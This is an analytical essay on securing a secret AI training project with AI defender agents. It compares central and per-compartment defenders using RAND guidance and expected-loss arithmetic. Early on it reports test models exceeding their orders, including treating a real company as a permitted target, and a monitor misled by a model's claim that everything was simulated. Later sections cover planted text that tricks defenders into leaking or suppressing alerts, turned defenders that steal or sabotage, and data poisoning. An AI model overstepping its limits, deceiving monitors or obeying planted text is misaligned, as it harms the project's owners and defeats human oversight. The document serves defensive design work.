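In all these cybersecurity tests, the testers had told the models to attack something and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A defender has different orders, but it would face some of the same incentives to exceed them. Suppose it follows the thief in the earlier example to the update server and finds the file that holds the server's password. It could use that password to look inside Program B and see where the thief went next. The order to find out what happened doesn't forbid this, and Opus 4.7 had treated a real company as a permitted target partly because the company was reachable.

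So a defender's limits should be set in its accounts and network connections, where a long investigation can't weaken them. If the defender's account has no permission to open the password file, that limit holds even if the model no longer retains its instructions. The Opus 4.6 incident suggests that the agent also needs a reliable way to stop and hand the case to a person.

Software that checks an agent's actions can help, but it can also be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the monitor couldn't see that reasoning, it flagged about half. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. A monitor for a classified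 network should therefore judge the defender's commands without relying on its explanation. This would also help keep compartments separate, since a list of commands usually reveals less than the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. That supports McKerchar's argument, but the isolation failed because of an ordinary mistake that nobody noticed at the time. Operators of a classified network would need to regularly test the barriers around a defender, including those between compartments.

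### Reading only, or also acting

A defender with read-only access could still leak secrets through its own answers. If a network-wide defender writes reports in ordinary sentences for Program A's analysts, planted text could cause it to include a file name from Program C. Fixed-format alerts leave much less room for such leaks, and closing the defender's other connections also helps.

A deceived defender can also miss an intruder. In the earlier calculation, four records together raised the chance of a theft to roughly 60 percent. If a planted message persuades the defender to disregard any one of them, the chance falls to about one in 13, which may be too low for anyone to act on. Permissions can't prevent this error. A better safeguard is to run conventional detection rules on the same records and allow the AI model to raise the priority of their alerts but never lower it. Pandey and Bhujang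 similarly recommend that a person review any decision to suppress an alert. Staff would then have to deal with more false alarms, which the AI was partly meant to reduce.

An intruder could also set off a false alert about the update server by planting a log entry, without controlling any program's defender. A person who checks the original records could catch the deception, but if the alert automatically triggers another program, the defender can in effect act, even if it has no formal right to.

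When a defender can act directly, the possible harm depends on which actions it can take. With an unrestricted command line and a privileged account, a deceived defender could delete logs, create accounts for the intruder or open a route out of the network. If it can only isolate machines from an approved list, the intruder can at most get it to isolate the wrong ones. A limit of, say, two machines an hour would keep that mistake from spreading through ten programs overnight. The same limit would slow the response to a real attack on 50 machines, so someone with the authority to lift it would have to be on duty.

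## A worked comparison for a classified AI training project

Suppose a government trains a large AI model in secret and uses AI defenders to protect the work. One defender could read the whole project's logs, or each compartment could have its own defender. The project is imaginary, but researchers have published detailed security advice for companies that train such models, and parts of that advice borrow from the rules for classified programs.

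### What an intruder could steal or sabotage

The project has four main assets.

| Asset | What it is | What a thief gains | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces, a terabyte or more | A working copy of the model | Delete them or swap in an altered copy |
| Training code | The programs and settings that turn data into weights | Methods for building similar models | Add a subtle error that makes the model worse |
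| Data pipeline | The training documents and the software that filters them | Secret documents from several agencies | Add documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour |
| Cluster controls | The software that assigns work to thousands of processors | The size and timetable of the project | Halt the training or run unapproved jobs |

A defender that an enemy has subverted could steal any data it can read, but it would need permission to make changes before it could sabotage anything directly.

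A defender can catch someone stealing the weights without being able to read them. It needs to know which accounts opened the files and how much data left the machines. It can also detect some sabotage without reading the files involved. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) recommends keeping a protected master copy of security software and frequently comparing the copies in use with it. The project could do the same for its training code by comparing file fingerprints, which show whether a file has changed but not what it contains.

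Fingerprints don't help if an insider gets a harmful change approved, or if a document was already poisoned when it arrived. To catch either problem, a defender has to read the actual code and documents. Better protection against sabotage can therefore increase how much a turned defender could steal.

### Published limits on access

RAND describes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers. Level 3 is for criminal groups and insiders, level 4 for most operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At level 3, RAND suggests these limits on who can work with the weights:

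- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through an interface that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies.

No outside service may have access to the weights, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless the number was very small, perhaps in the low tens, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

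These limits cap the number of people with access, so an AI defender could undermine them. If it could read the weights and 200 analysts could give it instructions, 200 more people would have indirect access to the weights. Since the defender can do its job without reading the weights, the simplest solution is to deny it read access.

Limiting the flow of data also makes the weights hard to steal. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying one terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data or less, but copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

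The same limit does little to protect the training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a 60-kilobyte description of the project's methods would get out in nine minutes. A defender that reads the commands engineers type would see many of these methods, even if it couldn't open the weights.

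Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, which become stricter at each of the five levels they define. At level 3, an organisation logs every transfer between compartments and analyses the logs centrally. At level 4, it gives each compartment separate encryption keys and removes as many shared services as it can, so that a single break-in doesn't expose several compartments. At level 5, the most sensitive compartments have separate staff, buildings and suppliers.

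The levels are cumulative, so a project at level 4 needs central analysis and as few shared services as possible. A defender that reads everything in every compartment is hard to reconcile with the limit on shared services, because it is itself a shared service with unusually wide access. A central defender that reads only the records of transfers between compartments would fit much better.

The strictest public proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run inside, and important operations on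 the weights require two authorised people. An AI agent that writes new commands as it investigates would probably break the rule on signed code, so it would have to work outside the enclave from exported logs.

The standard also covers data poisoning, a form of sabotage that RAND's 2024 report leaves out. All outside data must wait in a separate staging area while software checks it for poisoned content, and people review anything suspicious. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available checks are not enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

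An AI defender's action rights can also conflict with deliberate delays. At RAND's level 4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have time to object. A defender that could rewrite this code in seconds would take that time away. It could still be allowed to cut a connection immediately, since that only removes access, but a turned defender could use that right to halt the training.

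### Expected losses with one defender or ten

None of this advice establishes whether the project should have one defender or ten. A simple calculation with entirely invented numbers can show what the answer depends on.

Suppose the project has ten compartments: one for the weights, one for the cluster controls, two for the training code and six for data from different agencies. Losing any one compartment does 1 unit of damage. The project faces a serious attack every two years on average, and an undetected attack does 4 units of damage. Ten local defenders detect half of the attacks, while a central defender detects 80 percent. In any year, each local defender has a 2 percent chance of being turned against the project, and the central one has a 5 percent chance because it attracts more attackers and reads text from more places.

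The expected loss is the average yearly loss over many years:

expected loss = a(1 − d)L + cnV

Here *a* is the number of attacks a year, *d* the chance of detecting one, *L* the loss from an undetected attack, *c* the yearly chance that a defender is turned, *n* the number of compartments and *V* the value of each. The formula assumes that a detected attack causes no loss and that everything in the compartments a turned defender covers is lost.

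| | Ten local defenders | One central defender |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from undetected attacks | 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Loss from turned defenders | 0.02 × 10 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The central defender's net gain is what it saves through better detection, minus what it adds through its greater risk of being turned:

a(0.8 − 0.5)L − (0.05 − 0.02)nV = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

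On average, then, the project loses 0.3 units less each year with a central defender.

The risk of a turned defender should also include the possibility that it might do harm without anyone attacking it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) warns that an AI model whose goals differ from its operators' can pose the same risk inside a government agency as a disloyal employee, and that existing insider-risk programs don't yet cover this risk.

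### The chance of losing everything at once

The central design's extra loss from turned defenders comes entirely from its higher compromise rate. If every defender had a 5 percent chance of being turned each year, both designs would lose an average of 0.5 units a year and differ only in how the losses were spread. The yearly chance of losing all ten compartments would be 5 percent with the central defender, but about one in ten trillion with local defenders if their failures were unrelated.

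In practice, the local defenders' failures would probably be related, because the project would likely use ten copies of the same AI model. Suppose 30 percent of each local defender's risk comes from attacks that work on every copy at once. At the original rates, the yearly chance of a total loss is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for the local defenders, compared with 0.05 for the central one. The average loss from turned local defenders stays at 0.2 units, because each still has a 2 percent chance of being turned.

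Averages can be misleading for a project that runs only once. Over five years, the chance of a total loss would be about 23 percent with the central defender and 3 percent with the local ones. Officials might reasonably accept a higher average loss to reduce that risk.

The central design's gain of 0.3 units a year assumes that losing everything counts as 10 units, the sum of the parts. But the central design also makes a total loss more likely, by 0.05 − 0.006 = 0.044 a year. It loses its advantage if a total loss counts as more than about 16.8 units, which is 10 plus about 6.8 (0.3 / 0.044).

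Stealing everything might not be much worse than stealing the weights alone. RAND treats the weights as the product of all the other inputs. A thief who has them mainly needs computing power to run the model, so also taking the training data might add little. But a thief who also has the code and the data could train improved versions.

Sabotaging every compartment at once would probably do much more damage than the total from sabotaging each one separately. If a saboteur alters the training data in one compartment, staff can restore a clean copy and use logs from the other compartments to find out what happened. But if the saboteur could alter the weights, code, data, backups and logs together, nobody would know which copy to trust, and the project might have to start again.

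### Ten copies of one model

The 30 percent is invented, like the other numbers, and a slight change in what it describes changes the result a great deal. Suppose attackers have to turn each local defender separately, but 30 percent of successful attacks then spread to the other nine. A total loss can now start at any of the ten defenders, so its yearly chance is about 0.058, higher than the central defender's 0.05. The average loss from turned defenders rises from 0.2 to about 0.7.

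Spreading is plausible if the local defenders share an update server or send each other messages in natural language. To benefit from having ten defenders, the project would have to isolate them from each other as well as confine each one to its own compartment.

RAND counts security layers as independent only if each is expected to hold even after all the others have failed, so ten copies of the same model wouldn't qualify. It recommends two independent layers at security level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

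The project could reduce the shared risk by using models from different developers. Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend encrypting every link between sites with two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But variety also adds complexity and can lead to mistakes, according to the US government catalogue that contains the control they build on.

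Using different models as AI defenders may also mean accepting a weaker one. Suppose five compartments switch to a model that detects 40 percent of attacks instead of 50 percent. Average detection falls to 45 percent, which adds 0.1 units a year to the project's expected losses. But a single shared flaw can no longer expose all ten compartments, so the 0.006 chance of a total loss almost disappears. The switch is worthwhile only if losing all ten compartments together does about 17 units more harm than the sum of ten separate losses. If the two models are equally good, the main drawback is the extra work of running both.

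### Central reading with local action

A third design applies the Five Eyes agencies' split between a Reader and an Actuator to the whole project. It has one central reader, and each compartment has its own actuator software that sees only the reader's alerts. If the central reader were turned against the project, it could steal from every compartment, while a turned actuator could sabotage only its own compartment.

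Suppose half of each compartment's value is at risk from theft and half from sabotage, and detection stays at 80 percent. The expected losses are:

- **Undetected attacks:** 0.4, as with the fully central defender.
- **Turned central reader:** 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- **Turned acting software:** 0.02 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.1.

This design's total is 0.75 units a year, compared with 0.9 for the fully central design and 1.2 for the local one. The design also makes total sabotage much less likely, though the chance of total theft is still 5 percent a year.

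But a turned reader might be able to sabotage the project without action rights. It could falsely report an attack on the cluster controls, and the software in every compartment would then stop accepting work from them, halting the training. It could also get someone to isolate the machine that holds the last clean backup, shortly before a saboteur damages the working copy. If false alerts can do 60 percent as much damage as direct control, they add 0.15 units a year, and the third design is no better than the fully central one.

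The reader could also fail to report a real attack. The acting software would then do nothing, since it has no other source of information.

The project could let each local program read its own compartment's logs and check an alert before acting on it. A turned local program could then steal as well as sabotage, which adds 0.1 units a year. The change is worthwhile if it prevents at least two-thirds of the 0.15 units of sabotage that a turned reader could cause with false alerts. Local programs might also notice some attacks themselves, which would add to the benefit. The project could also require two people to approve anything hard to reverse, such as deleting a backup, and let alerts automatically trigger only short pauses.

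### If the weights are worth more than the rest

The ten compartments probably differ in value. Suppose the compartment holding the weights is worth 7 units and the other nine are worth 3 units in total. This doesn't change the expected loss from turned defenders in the original two designs, but it makes a mixed design more attractive.

In the mixed design, the weights have their own local defender and a central defender covers everything else. The loss from turned defenders is 0.05 × 3 + 0.02 × 7 = 0.29 units a year, compared with 0.5 if the central defender covers all ten compartments. Detection would probably be worse, because an intruder who moves from the training code to the weights would cross from one defender's view to the other's. The mixed design still does better than the fully central one if it detects more than about 70 percent of attacks.

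The weights are also well suited to a local defender. Few people and programs should be using them, so unusual access stands out. The local defender could report to the central one which accounts opened a connection and how many bytes left the compartment, without showing it anything else inside.

### Which inputs matter most

For the original comparison between ten local defenders and one central defender, the table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the central design lost its advantage. It leaves out any extra harm from a total loss.

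| Input | Value used | The central design loses its advantage if the value is | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks a year | 0.5 | Below 0.25 | No usable rate for a project like this |
| Cost of an undetected attack | 4 | Below 2 | A judgement for the project |
| Central detection | 0.8 | Below 0.65 | Mixed results, mostly from unclassified data |
| Yearly chance that the central defender is turned | 0.05 | Above 0.08 | Test results per attempt, not per year |
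| Yearly chance that a local defender is turned | 0.02 | No value would be low enough | Test results per attempt, not per year |
| Value of each compartment | 1 | Above 2 | A judgement for the project |

Two modest changes together would reverse the result. If the central defender detects 70 percent of attacks and has a 7 percent chance of being turned, the project loses 0.1 units a year more than it would with local defenders. Making the local defenders impossible to turn wouldn't reverse the result by itself, because the central design would still gain 0.1 units a year through better detection.

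The case for the central design gets stronger as attacks become more frequent and as missing one does more harm, which helps to explain why people who expect constant attacks by AI agents want broad visibility. The case gets weaker as the compartments become more valuable. A very secret project that attackers haven't found yet faces few attacks and has a great deal to lose, so it has more reason to keep its defenders apart.

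The detection rates are the easiest inputs to improve, because the project could stage the same attacks against both designs.

The chance that a defender is turned is much harder to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate the feasibility of each method of attack from 1 to 5, but a rating of 4 can't be converted into a yearly probability. The project could hire attackers to measure how often an attempt succeeds, but it would have to guess how many attempts a foreign intelligence service would make in a year.

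There is no public figure for the share of attacks that would work on every copy of a model. The central design would lose its advantage once a total loss was 6 units worse than the sum of its parts if no attacks did, or 10 units worse if all did. The project could narrow this range by testing whether an attack that subverts one local defender also subverts the others when each has its own compartment's logs and instructions.
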